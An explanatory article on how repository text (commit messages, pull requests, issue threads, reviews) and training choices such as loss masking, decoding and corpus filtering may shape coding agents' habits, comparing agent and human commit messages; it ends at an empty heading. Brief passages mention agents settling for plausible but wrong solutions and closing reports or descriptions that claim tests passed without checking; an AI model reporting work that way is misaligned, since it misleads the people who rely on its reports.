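# Commit messages, code reviews and issue trackers as sources of coding models' working habits

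## Repository text and four explanations of a coding model's habits

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs. Developers train these models on source code and on the text that surrounds it, including commit messages that describe changes, threads that report bugs, and programmers' reviews of one another's work. This text contains a great deal of programming knowledge, along with the habits of its writers, who were often rushed and sometimes irritable. Many coding models now work inside coding agents, which are programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. These agents write their own commit messages, pull request descriptions and review replies. Their habits in this writing may come from the human text used in training or from other sources.

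### One bug from report to merge

In a hypothetical case, a small library for reading calendar files crashes when an event has no end time. A user opens an *issue*, a tracked report on the project's page, and pastes in the error. A maintainer tries a file on her own machine and sees no crash. She could then close the issue with "works for me", and the thread would end confidently with the problem unsolved.

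Suppose she does reproduce the crash. A colleague adds one line that supplies a default end time and saves it as a *commit*, a recorded change to the code with a message describing it. The message may explain the cause, or it may just read "fix bug". If he also renames some variables and reindents a function in the same commit, it becomes a *tangled commit*, one that mixes its stated purpose with unrelated changes. Above the new line he may leave "TODO: handle time zones", which researchers call *self-admitted technical debt*, a comment admitting that the code is unfinished or poor.

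He then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the commit, with a description and a review thread. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) calls a pull request richer than a commit, since other people can comment on it, ask for revisions and decide whether to merge it. The description can be any length, and it can claim that all tests pass when he ran none. In his, he writes "Fixes #212". On GitHub, a code-hosting site, putting "close", "fix" or "resolve" before an issue number links the pull request to that issue, according to GitHub's *Using keywords in issues and pull requests*, and the issue closes automatically when someone merges the pull request. GitHub's *Closing issues using keywords* adds that the same words work in a commit message. GitHub doesn't check that the crash is gone, so a closed issue may mean only that one person typed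 a keyword and another merged the pull request.

A reviewer reads a code change before it is merged. The reviewer may write only "looks good to me", which is called an *LGTM approval*, or may ask a question, such as how the code handles time zones. The author may then fix the problem, defend the original choice, or accept a mistaken objection. If the reviewer rejects the change, the author may reply with an insult.

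### Habit and ability

A working habit here means a recurring choice about how to do or report work when the task leaves that choice open. For example, two agents may show equal ability by fixing the calendar crash with the same line and passing the same tests, but differ in their habits because one writes "fix bug" as the commit message and the other writes a paragraph.

Agents differ in this way, and more in their prose than in their code. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of five agent products had written a pull request. On a balanced sample, its F1 score was 0.89 from descriptions and commit messages alone, and 0.59 from the lines of code the pull request added. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 1.

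Habit and ability overlap, though. When a task doesn't specify whether to run the tests before announcing success, the agent's choice affects how many bugs it fixes. Measured ability also depends on the software around the model, its *harness*, which supplies the tools, the instructions and the loop that keeps the work going. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and found that swapping the harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, with exceptions for particular pairings. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a much larger effect under tight memory limits, where a harness that shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. A comparison of habits therefore has to name the harness as well as the model.

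### How training turns text into behaviour

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large and varied body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues documents and has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

*Mid-training* comes next, on a smaller and more carefully selected body of text, which for coding models can include whole repositories and pull requests. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stresses its purpose of strengthening chosen abilities, such as coding, without losing general ones.

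*Post-training* covers the last two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates demonstrations, which for an agent are often *agentic traces*, recorded runs with their messages, tool calls and results. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a test suite or a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Test suites don't check commit messages, so a reward based on tests alone doesn't consistently push the model towards either "fix bug" or the paragraph, though a grader who reads the messages could push it strongly towards one of them.

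Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share one objective, the next-token loss. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) writes it with a mask:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, $x$ is the surrounding context, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the actual next token. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make $L$ small. A token given probability 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, while one given 0.9 adds only 0.11. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for tokens that serve only as context.

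In ordinary pretraining the mask is 1 nearly everywhere, so each token of an insult under a rejected pull request counts as much as each token of the code above it. For fine-tuning on agentic traces, *What Broke & Why* (2026) instead sets the mask to 1 for the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and to 0 for tool results, user messages and the system prompt. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) does the same for coding agents. When an agent in such a trace lists the repository's past commits, the mask is 1 for the command, 0 for the old messages it returns, and 1 for the new commit message the agent then writes.

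A history full of "fix bug" thus doesn't directly train the model to write "fix bug", but it can still influence what the model learns. *ACC* (2026) explains that masked tool output affects learning indirectly, through the later tokens that the model does have to predict. If the demonstrated messages resemble the old ones just above them, the model learns to match the messages in its context. Some developers mask more than tool output. *MusaCoder* (2026) also masks the model's own earlier failed attempts, so that training does not reproduce broken code. How much masking affects habits is unknown. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compared training with and without masking on a small set of code traces and found a marginal difference in task performance, but the style of the messages could change even if performance did not.

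### What happens to a habit found in 20% of the data

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 messages on one-line fixes. Two hundred read "fix bug", and the other 800 are all different. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to "fix bug" and $q = 0.2$ its share of the data. Counting only whether a message is "fix bug" or something else, the average loss is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at exactly $p = q$. It comes to 0.50 at $p = 0.2$, to 0.64 at $p = 0.05$ and to 1.86 at $p = 0.9$. The loss punishes a model for writing "fix bug" too rarely as well as too often, and a model that fits the data well ends up near 20%.

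The message a user sees depends on how the software picks text from those probabilities. *Sampling* draws at random in proportion to them, so "fix bug" appears about one time in five. A rule that always takes the most likely complete message produces "fix bug" every time, since 0.2 is greater than 0.001. Many systems fall between the two, using a *temperature* setting that sharpens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, and if it acted on whole messages, "fix bug" would make up 98% of the output.

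Real systems generate text one token at a time. *Greedy decoding* picks the most likely token at each step, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it myopic for that reason. If 300 of the other 800 messages began with "update" and none with "fix", greedy decoding would start with "update" and produce a message that occurred only once. Sampling token by token avoids this problem because the probabilities of the steps multiply to give the probability of the whole message.

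An older experiment on translation models supports this. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) varied how often one alternative replaced another in the training data. Samples matched the data at every rate, while beam search, which looks for a high-probability whole sentence, greatly over-produced the majority alternative. With only two alternatives, a 20% habit would therefore nearly disappear under beam search. "Fix bug" is chosen in the invented case only because the other messages are split among many different wordings. An agent may therefore write a phrase in 90% of its commits even if the phrase was far less common in its training text, or never write a phrase that appeared there often.

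### Four explanations

*Frequency imitation* is the case just worked through: the model reproduces a habit about as often as the habit occurs in its training text.

*Contextual imitation* means that the model reproduces the habits of the particular repository or conversation in its prompt. Suppose a quarter of all repositories are messy and use "fix bug" for 80% of their one-line fixes, while the rest never use it. The overall share is again 20%, but a model that can see the project's history does best by predicting 80% in the messy repositories and zero in the others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that a writer's traits and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the text easier to predict. However, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that style mismatches accounted for 23.4% of the revisions that agent-written pull requests needed.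 The agents of 2025 were weaker than today's, but if they had a strong and automatic tendency to copy their surroundings, there should have been fewer mismatches to correct.

*Post-training* can instill a habit through the demonstrations and the scores, regardless of the human record. It also tends to narrow output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family with a checkpoint released from every stage, and found that the same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. Eight hundred different messages could thus become one house style, set by whoever assembled the demonstrations.

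*Product instructions and templates* reach the model with every request. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. In the latest releases, the researchers' 21-character test prompt made up less than 0.1% of the text. In 492 of 493 captured releases of Anthropic's Claude Code, the product told the model to end commit messages with a line naming Claude as co-author. In 186 of them, it banned code comments unless the user asked for them. Any study of the comments in Claude's code during those months probably measured the effect of that ban.

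Text that a product adds to commit messages can also be mistaken for a model's writing style. Ghaleb found that 84% of raw commit messages from the agent Devin and 55% of those from GitHub Copilot ran over several lines. After Ghaleb removed automatic trailers, the shares fell to 28% and 2%.

The explanations make different predictions, which the table sets out for each one acting alone.

| Explanation | Base model, sampled | Messy versus tidy repository | Different products on one model |
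|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency imitation | Shows the habit at about its rate in the training text | Same rate in both | Same rate in each |
| Contextual imitation | Shows the habit when the prompt contains examples of it | More of the habit in the messy repository | Differs only if the products put different repository text in the prompt |
| Post-training | Lacks the habit, or shows it at a clearly different rate | Same rate in both, unless training favoured matching the surroundings | Same rate in each |
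| Product instructions or templates | Lacks the habit without the product's text | Same rate in both, unless the instructions say to match the repository | Differs, and can change overnight with a new release |

The predictions of the frequency-imitation and post-training explanations differ only in the base-model column. Outsiders cannot test the base model if its developer publishes only the finished version.

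The repository column requires data on the same agent in different repositories, which public sources seldom provide. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 285 of 392 repositories had received pull requests from only one agent, so pooled figures mix each agent's habits with those of the projects that use it.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, come closest to a clean test of the product explanation. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, with nearly identical system prompts. In the OpenHands harness, one model settled for a plausible but wrong solution six times and the other did so eight times. Neither did so in the other two harnesses. These numbers are small and concern failures, not prose, but they suggest that the design of a product's tools and retry loop can shape behaviour even when the written instructions hardly differ.

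The four explanations can combine, and probably do in finished products. Since release 2.1.154, Claude Code has included an instruction for the model to "match its comment density", where "its" refers to the surrounding code. A researcher who compared messy and tidy repositories would see contextual imitation, but the cause would be this product instruction.

Models may also learn rules that products once stated in their prompts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), by Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, compares agents' source code from April and July 2026. In that time, the newest prompts for OpenAI's Codex dropped their ban on committing without being asked. The researchers suggest that models had by then learned such norms, but this is a guess based on source code, without evidence from training data.

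Pretraining may also affect the finished assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions linked to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on stories about human characters passed some of the characters' quirks on to the assistant, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. Neither paper tested whether a habit of writing terse commit messages is passed on in the same way.

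Finally, text from coding products becomes part of the repository record. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI authorship, including co-author trailers, in 334 of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labels as human. A later model that trains on such pages could write the trailer without being instructed to.

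## What training corpora take from commits, pull requests, issues and Stack Overflow

Several teams that release open models have described their training corpora, the bodies of text used to train the models. They report which developer records they gathered, which they threw away, and which parts of the remaining text the model had to predict. An outsider can work out from these accounts which habits a model had the chance to learn, but not whether it learned them, because the teams tested their models on programming tasks, not on writing commit messages or answering reviewers.

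### Early corpora

CommitPack, a dataset released with *OctoPack* (2023), holds 4 TB of GitHub commits from 2016 and earlier, each of which changes a single file. Its developers used rule-based filters to reduce it to CommitPackFT, a 2 GB set for fine-tuning, discarding 99.95% of the text. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low yield to programmers who write cryptic descriptions and bots that mostly update configuration files. Even after the filters removed short and unhelpful messages, the median message in CommitPackFT has only 43 characters, the length of "Fix crash when an event has no end time set".

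*StarCoder* (2023) describes a model also trained on conversations from issues and pull requests. Its dataset, StarCoderData, contains 54 GB of GitHub issues and 32 GB of commits alongside 783 GB of code, so issues and commits make up about a tenth of the total. The dataset was still in use three years after its release, when *EngGPT2* (2026) reported training a model on a subset of it.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that pull requests supplied 19.5 billion training tokens, issues 11.1 billion, and Stack Overflow 10.3 billion. Together they made up 4.5% of the unique tokens for the largest of the three StarCoder 2 models and 6.6% for the smallest. Most of the rest was source code.

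The developers dropped Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers. They found that errors in the data dump had attached many answers to the wrong questions. To fix this, they had a language model rate 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, then trained a small classifier on the best 10,000 and on deliberately mismatched pairs. They removed questions whose answers the classifier scored low. The classifier tests whether an answer belongs to its question, so a rude answer that stays on topic can pass as easily as a polite one.

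### Mid-training on pull requests

Developer records make up a much larger share of mid-training. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained a 72-billion-parameter base model on about 150 billion tokens built from millions of GitHub issues and pull requests. About 50 billion tokens were code changes rewritten as tasks with answers, 20 billion were the commits of pull requests in sequence, and 20 billion were synthetic reasoning and simulated agent runs. The researchers gave the synthetic part four times its natural weight, so it made up about 80 billion of the 150 billion training tokens.

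*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger efforts. GLM-5's developers built 160 billion tokens of software-engineering data from roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests, but did not publish a detailed recipe. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues developed their own recipe at the chip company NVIDIA and tested it on two of the company's Nemotron models. The NVIDIA recipe uses the following sources.

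| Source | Share of training tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% | Merged pull requests with code, descriptions, linked issues and review discussions |
| Repositories | 20.0% | Whole repositories, with related files next to each other |
| Pretraining replay | 20.0% | Text from the base model's earlier training |
| Agentic traces | 10.0% | Recorded runs from more than ten harnesses |
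| Long-context data | 5.0% | Material for handling long inputs |
| Diff data | 3.0% | Commit histories and edits across several files |
| Build and test logs | 1.2% | System logs and the output of automated builds |

The largest source comes from 12.1 million merged pull requests, all from repositories with at least ten stars, which are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. In the longest run, the model trained on 205 billion tokens of this material. The agentic traces are a smaller part of the mix, but a model trained without them gained less after fine-tuning.

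### Clean-PR's filter, step by step

In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how many pull requests fell into each category of noise. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories and kept 3.05 million (18.59%) in a corpus called Clean-PR.

They first filtered by file type, keeping a pull request only if it changed at least one source file in one of 12 programming languages and every other file in it was of a type listed for that language. A Python change could include a README or configuration file, for instance. From the pull requests that passed, the researchers kept only the source files. Pull requests without core source changes made up 38.06% of the raw collection.

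The researchers next filtered out bots by matching usernames against patterns such as names ending in "bot" and the names of well-known services. They also dropped pull requests whose only participants were bots. Suspected bot activity affected 25.10% of the collection.

Pull requests also had to be merged or approved, and 24.50% were neither. Titles needed at least 10 characters and could not contain words such as "bump" or "release", which mark routine maintenance. Descriptions needed more than 20 characters.

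Finally, the researchers checked the code, removing pull requests with missing files or changes (13.66%). They converted each remaining change into search-and-replace blocks, applied the blocks to the old code, and kept the example only if the result matched the new code exactly. The patch failed this validation in 4.10% of cases.

The percentages add up to 105%, although the filter removed only 81% of the collection, because a pull request can fall into several categories. The published counts have no row for short titles or descriptions, so it isn't clear how many pull requests the filter removed for that reason.

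For the final training set, the researchers also removed pull requests that changed more than five source files, applied limits on format and length, and kept at most 2,000 from any one repository. This left 2.02 million pull requests, which averaged 59.5 words of description and 2.1 comments.

The calendar fix from the earlier example would fail both length checks, because its title, "fix bug", has 7 characters and its description, "Fixes #212", has 10. The author could pass both by changing the title to "Fix the bug" and the description to "Fixes #212. All tests pass.", even if he had run no tests.

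The researchers designed these rules to improve code editing, so any effect on working habits is a by-product. They trained one model on Clean-PR and another on a similar amount of data prepared from the same raw collection in the style of StarCoder2. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests, the Clean-PR model solved 30.6% and the other solved 20.4%.

### What the filters do to each habit

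**Terse messages.** The length rules remove the shortest pull request titles and descriptions. Clean-PR also adds the text of linked issues, so a short description often appears beside a full bug report. Commit messages are filtered less. Singhal and colleagues kept only commit histories whose changes could be replayed exactly, and they removed secrets and generated files. They describe no minimum message length, so a message like "Fix bug" would stay in the data.

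**TODO stubs.** No filter described here looks for comments such as TODO in otherwise acceptable code. For StarCoder2, the developers took only the latest version of each repository, so the TODOs left in the code are those that nobody had resolved. They also discarded most plain-text files but kept those with a few specific names, including "todo". Commit histories are more balanced because they can show a TODO being replaced by working code.

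Removing the 24.50% of pull requests that were neither merged nor approved removes no quick approvals, so it multiplies their share of the remaining pull requests by 1/0.755, or 1.32. If 30% of all pull requests had received only a "looks good to me", the share after this step would be about 40%. Removing bot pull requests probably lowers the share, because maintainers often merge routine updates without comment.

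The StarCoder2 developers also deleted comments of fewer than 20 characters, except review comments. If a maintainer posted "Looks good to me" (16 characters) in the general thread, it would be deleted, and the record would show the pull request merged without that approval.

The effect of **early closure** depends on how the issue entered the corpus. StarCoder2's developers collected issues as conversations, including the closing event. They removed issues with fewer than 200 characters and generally favoured those with at least two participants. The calendar issue closed with "works for me" would pass these filters if the user had pasted in a long enough error. Clean-PR takes in issues only through accepted pull requests, so an issue that a maintainer dismissed without a code change would usually be missing.

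Pairing issues with accepted changes has its own bias, since nearly every bug report in such a corpus comes with an apparent fix. Clean-PR links an issue to a pull request when the issue's number appears in the title or description, even if the author mentioned it only in passing. Singhal and colleagues had a language model check each pair for seven faults, including a wrong issue number and a partial fix. This should remove some pairs in which the change does not resolve the issue.

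**Mixed changes.** Limits on the number of files remove the broadest changes. Yang and colleagues allowed at most three Python files in their rewritten tasks and five in their commit sequences. However, a bug fix and a needless reindentation in the same file would pass any such limit. Clean-PR also removed documentation and configuration changes from the training text, which can make a pull request look more focused than it was.

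The NVIDIA filter deals with the problem more directly. One of the seven faults it checks for is a pull request that does much more than the issue asks, and the researchers repaired some of these by splitting off the unrelated changes. This check covers only pull requests with a linked issue. For the rest, the researchers used simple rules, such as removing changes of three lines or fewer, which would discard a one-line fix but could keep a sprawling change.

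**Hostile replies.** None of the filters described here tests for rudeness, but removing rejected pull requests removes many of the arguments that followed a rejection, including the insults. Disputes that ended in a merge stay in, as do angry comments in issues that passed StarCoder2's filters. StarCoder2's developers treated the number of participants as a sign of quality, and a heated thread usually has several. They also replaced usernames with numbers, which protects the people involved but doesn't change the tone.

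These judgements come from reading the rules. Nobody has published counts of each habit before and after filtering, so apart from the simple calculation for quick approvals, the size of the effects is unknown.

Filters also can't detect false descriptions. In the sample record Zhu and colleagues use to illustrate their data, the issue reports a crash when a batch contains one item, but the pull request is titled "Fix crash on empty input list". The title is long enough, the maintainer approved the change in one short comment, and the code is valid.

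### Which text the model learns to write

Teams differ widely in which parts of the surviving text they mask from the loss.

| Training text | Included in the loss | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues: code changes | New code | Description of the change, old code |
| Yang and colleagues: rewritten tasks | Files to edit, issue discussion, edits | Instructions, issue report, existing code |
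| Yang and colleagues: simulated agent runs | Commit messages as reasoning, edits, tool results | System prompt |
| Singhal and colleagues: commit histories | Commit messages, changes, final file | Hashes, authors, dates, licence text |
| Singhal and colleagues: agentic traces | The agent's messages and tool calls | Tool results |

In Zi and colleagues' experiments, the model read a description of a change and wrote the code. A long, careful commit message could help it understand the task, but it was not directly trained to write such messages.

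Yang and colleagues did the opposite in two places. When a pull request had a linked issue, they put the issue's discussion at the start of the answer the model had to produce, hoping the model would learn to reason about the edit. The model therefore practised writing the discussion, including any "works for me" comments or insults to the maintainer that other filters had not removed.

They also rewrote the commits of some pull requests as agent runs. Each commit message became the agent's reasoning, and each code change became the action that followed. A developer who wrote "fix bug" was labelling finished work, but in the rewritten run those two words are the agent's only reasoning before it edits the file. This could teach a model to act with little explanation, though the synthetic data also included long reasoning that might counteract this.

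The researchers wrote one habit into these runs themselves, rather than taking it from human developers or a model. They had the simulated agent open a file that didn't need changing, then inserted a line such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file", so that the model would learn to check itself. If the finished model often used this phrase, the source would be a template its developers wrote.

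The two teams also treated tool results differently. Yang and colleagues included them in the loss so that the model would learn how its environment responds. Singhal and colleagues tried both options and masked tool results, because including them lowered the SWE-bench Verified score from 37.8% to 27.5%. If tool results aren't masked, the model is also trained to generate any earlier commit messages and review comments that the agent reads through its tools.

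The NVIDIA team masked repetitive formatting text in the pull requests that make up 40.8% of its blend. Its description doesn't make clear how much of the review discussion the model had to predict. Clean-PR's training format places the comments after the code edits. If the comments aren't masked, the model learns to follow a change with the reviewer's response, including a short approval.

### Agent-written text as training data

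AgentPack is a collection of 1.8 million code changes that people made with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent between April and early October 2025. Zi and colleagues found them by looking for Claude Code's co-author line, the link in Codex's pull requests to the original conversation, and the author name on commits by Cursor's agent.

AgentPack collects code changes written by agents, on the premise that they are better training data than human commits. A 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, solved 39% of a set of Python bug-fixing problems before fine-tuning, 45% after training on an earlier dataset of human commits, and 50% after training on AgentPack. Results like this give developers a reason to train on more agent-written text.

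The collection is selective. Programmers probably never committed many of the agents' failed attempts and may have edited the successful ones before committing them. They can also turn off the signatures, which makes the agents' changes look entirely human-written.

Agent-written changes can also enter a corpus unintentionally. Clean-PR's filter identifies bots by username, but agents often work under their users' accounts. The filter would miss these changes even if the commit message lists the agent as a co-author. A collection of recent pull requests can therefore contain a good deal of agent-written text even if its developers removed the bots.

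The age of a corpus can help show where a habit came from. Claude Code came out in February 2025, and the source code in StarCoder2's training data dates from September 2023 or earlier, so a habit in that data can't have come from today's coding agents, although simpler code-completion tools already existed. A researcher who finds the same habit in a corpus from 2026 would first have to separate the human writing from the agents'. That has become harder because GitHub removed commit messages from its public events feed in October 2025.

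The most direct route is training on agentic traces. NVIDIA's blend contains about 39 billion tokens of them, from more than a million runs. NVIDIA filtered out unfinished runs, repetitive loops, malformed tool calls and cases where the agent had found the solution online or in the repository's history. In an early version of the data, this removed only about 1% of the runs. The filters it lists don't check whether the agent's closing report was accurate.

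To compare their models, the researchers then fine-tuned them on about 430,000 further runs, most of them generated by another model, GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 tends to end its work with a long, confident summary, the Nemotron models were trained on many examples of it. The researchers did not test this, but GLM-5.2 is probably a likelier source for the style of an agent's final report than the human pull requests, which came earlier in training and in a different format.

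### What developers leave undisclosed

The NVIDIA account is unusually detailed, even for an open model. Singhal and colleagues write that technical reports on leading coding models describe mid-training in general terms but rarely explain how the developers built, filtered and weighted the data. They have yet to release their own processing scripts and information about the training set.

Outsiders know much less about the closed models behind Claude Code and Codex. The companies don't seem to have published a list of their training sources with the share of each, or explained how they filtered issue threads, which traces they used or what they masked. These models probably trained on public code and some of the discussion around it. But outsiders can't say what share of that text showed a given habit, and frequency imitation makes no precise prediction without that number.

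Knowing the corpus wouldn't settle the cause either. Claude Code's commit messages in AgentPack have a median length of 490 characters, more than 11 times the median in CommitPackFT. Part of the gap may be due to larger changes, since the median change is 93 lines in AgentPack and 4 in CommitPackFT. Even so, if the model behind Claude Code learned from human commits like those in CommitPackFT, it did not simply reproduce their length. Later training, the product's instructions or the larger tasks must account for the difference, and the corpus alone can't show how much each contributed.

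## Commit messages: human and agent habits compared

Claude Code's median commit message in AgentPack is 11 times as long as the median in CommitPackFT, but the two sets come from different projects and different years, and one was strictly filtered. A closer comparison is between agents and people who work in the same repositories in the same months. Such comparisons are *observational*, meaning that researchers collect existing messages and don't control who gets which task.

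### AIDev and its labels

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset behind many of these studies. The dataset holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 repositories, up to August 1, 2025. Studies of commit messages mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, for which the dataset also includes commits and reviews. Codex made 21,799 of these pull requests and Claude Code only 459, so an average over the whole subset mostly reflects Codex.

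Labels on agent work generally depend on traces agents leave, such as account names, branch names and co-author lines. Users can turn many of these off, and the defaults change. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed in three consecutive releases. A label on a pull request also doesn't identify who wrote each commit inside it.

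Some commits can't be attributed with certainty to a human or an agent. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, but its commits carried no AI signature, and the contributor admitted only to using AI for autocompletion. A dataset that relies on signatures to identify AI commits would count these as human.

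"Human" in these studies means that the researchers found no known trace of an agent. Ghaleb found 334 pull requests with signs of AI authorship, but these are only the detectable cases. Agent commits hidden in the human group make it look more like the agent group, so the true gap in habits is probably wider than the measured one, unless people who remove the agent's signature also shorten the commit message.

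### What people write

In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set the standard that later studies use. They read 46 papers and the top 50 search results on the subject, and surveyed 30 experienced developers, about 93% of whom agreed that a message should explain both what changed and why. In the calendar example, "Add default end time" describes what changed, and "events without an end time crashed the parser" explains why.

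The researchers then labelled 1,597 messages from five popular Java projects. On average, 56% included both what changed and why, 28% left out why, and 12% left out what changed. The share with both ranged from 42% to 82% across the five, so habits depend heavily on the project.

The labelling rules were lenient. A link to an issue counted as a reason, so adding "Fixes #212" to "Add default end time" would turn a deficient message into a good one. The researchers also excused a missing reason if it was obvious, as in "fix typo a->an". They chose active, popular projects because they expected good messages there. They cite an older survey of more than 23,000 projects in which about 14% of messages were empty and 66% had only a few words.

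Sixty-five of the 1,597 messages contained neither part. Some were a single word, such as "Polish", and others gave only the scope of the change, as in "minor changes in test". One message, "Kent & Erich patch swallowing in Merlin", was unrelated to the change.

Human commit messages are short, even after filtering for quality. *CoCoRerank* (2026) describes a recent dataset of 86,688 filtered commits in which 96% of the subject lines (the first line of a message) have fewer than 16 tokens.

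### Whether early models copied the noise

Long before coding agents, researchers trained small models to write commit messages from code changes. Many used CommitGen, a dataset of about 32,000 commits from popular Java projects. *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 16% of the dataset's messages were noise, a figure it takes from *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018). These were messages written by bots and trivial messages written by people.

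Tao and colleagues tested an early translation model, also called CommitGen, separately on the noisy messages and on the rest. They scored it with a version of BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words and phrases of a generated message overlap with the developer's. The model scored 19.09 on the other messages and 94.43 on the noisy ones, which it had learned to reproduce almost word for word.

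This is weaker evidence of a bad habit than it looks. Bots write formulaic messages for formulaic changes, such as a new version number, and a model that predicts the formula is correct. A bad habit would be writing a generic message for a change that needed a specific one, and the scores don't measure how often that happens. There is a hint of such a habit, though, because the model's score on the ordinary messages rose to 21.60 when Tao and colleagues trained it without the noisy ones, even though it had fewer examples to learn from.

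In one such failure, the developer had written "Fix reported leaks" and the model generated "Fix a bug in SnappyFramedEncoderTest". In another, the developer's message began with "fixed" in square brackets, named the method with the bug and added that he "had to clear buffer first". The model copied the bracketed tag, named a different method that appeared in the header of the code change, and left out the reason.

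*RACE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also describes the output of such models as sometimes repetitive or redundant. *Using Large Language Models for Commit Message Generation* (2024) warns that models trained on poor human messages might learn to replicate them, but does not test this by varying the quality of the training messages.

Repetition in the data made the problem hard to see. In the CommitGen dataset, 29% of the test messages also appeared in the training set. NNGen, a program that copies the message of the most similar old change, beat all the trained models that Tao and colleagues tested on that dataset. On a dataset without duplicates, NNGen's score fell from 34.74 to 9.07. *CommitBench* (Schall and Czinczoll, 2024) likewise found that biases in the older datasets could give worse models higher scores.

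*On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours* (Etemadi, 2020) found that in most cases NNGen gained nothing from other projects' messages. Tao and colleagues saw scores drop when the training data did not include the test projects. Much of what the early systems learned was therefore how particular projects wrote their messages, which is closer to contextual imitation than to frequency imitation.

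### Agents and people in the same repositories

Horikawa and colleagues provide the most careful comparison of today's agents with people. They used AIDev only to find repositories, then collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 of them. Each repository existed before the end of March 2020 and had at least 400 commits in each of three 15-month periods. The first period ended in June 2021, just before GitHub previewed Copilot as a code-completion tool. The second ran from September 2023 to December 2024, and the third, when coding agents were widely available, from June 2025 to August 2026.

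The researchers identified Claude Code by its co-author line and the other agents by their accounts. They left out Codex because they couldn't identify its commits either way. They compared agents only with people who committed to the same repository in the third period, so a project's customs affect both groups.

In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human message. People and agents barely differ in their use of *conventional prefixes*, which are standard labels such as "fix:" or "feat:" that some projects put at the start of every message.

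| Agent | Labelled commits | Repositories compared | Chance that the agent's message has more words | Difference in prefix use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 461 | 85% | 2.1 points |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 202 | 71% | 0 points |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 13 | 85% | 14.4 points |

The last two columns restate the effect sizes that Horikawa and colleagues report for the median repository. The chance applies to one agent message and one human message drawn at random, with ties counted as half. The last column is in percentage points. Cursor's figures come from only 13 repositories.

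Larger changes can explain only part of the extra length of agents' commit messages. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also found that AI-assisted commits tend to add more lines in more files than human ones. But in Horikawa and colleagues' data, the differences in the code were small or negligible, while the differences in word count were medium to large.

Merging may also inflate the numbers. GitHub can *squash* a pull request, combining its commits into one whose message may list the original messages. The researchers did not filter out squashed commits. People's pull requests are squashed too, so this widens the gap only if agents' pull requests are squashed more often or contain more text.

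Claude Code follows a repository's prefix convention but not its usual message length, which helps show where its habits come from. If it imitated the most common human messages, it would write short ones, because the median human message in these repositories had between 7 and 9 words in every period. If it imitated the messages already in the repository, it would also write short ones wherever most of those were short. Its messages are longer, which again points to post-training or product instructions.

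The prefixes fit contextual imitation, since an agent that reads the project's history can see whether its messages start with "fix:". But an instruction to follow the project's format would have the same result, as would an automatic check that rejects messages without a prefix but leaves their length to the agent. A small difference in prefix use is also uninformative in projects where nobody uses prefixes, and the median doesn't show how many of those there were.

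An agent may therefore imitate a repository's existing style selectively, copying features that are easy to state as rules and keeping its own style in everything else. Testing this would require giving the same agent the same task in repositories with long and short histories, with no instructions about style.

### How much of the difference is length

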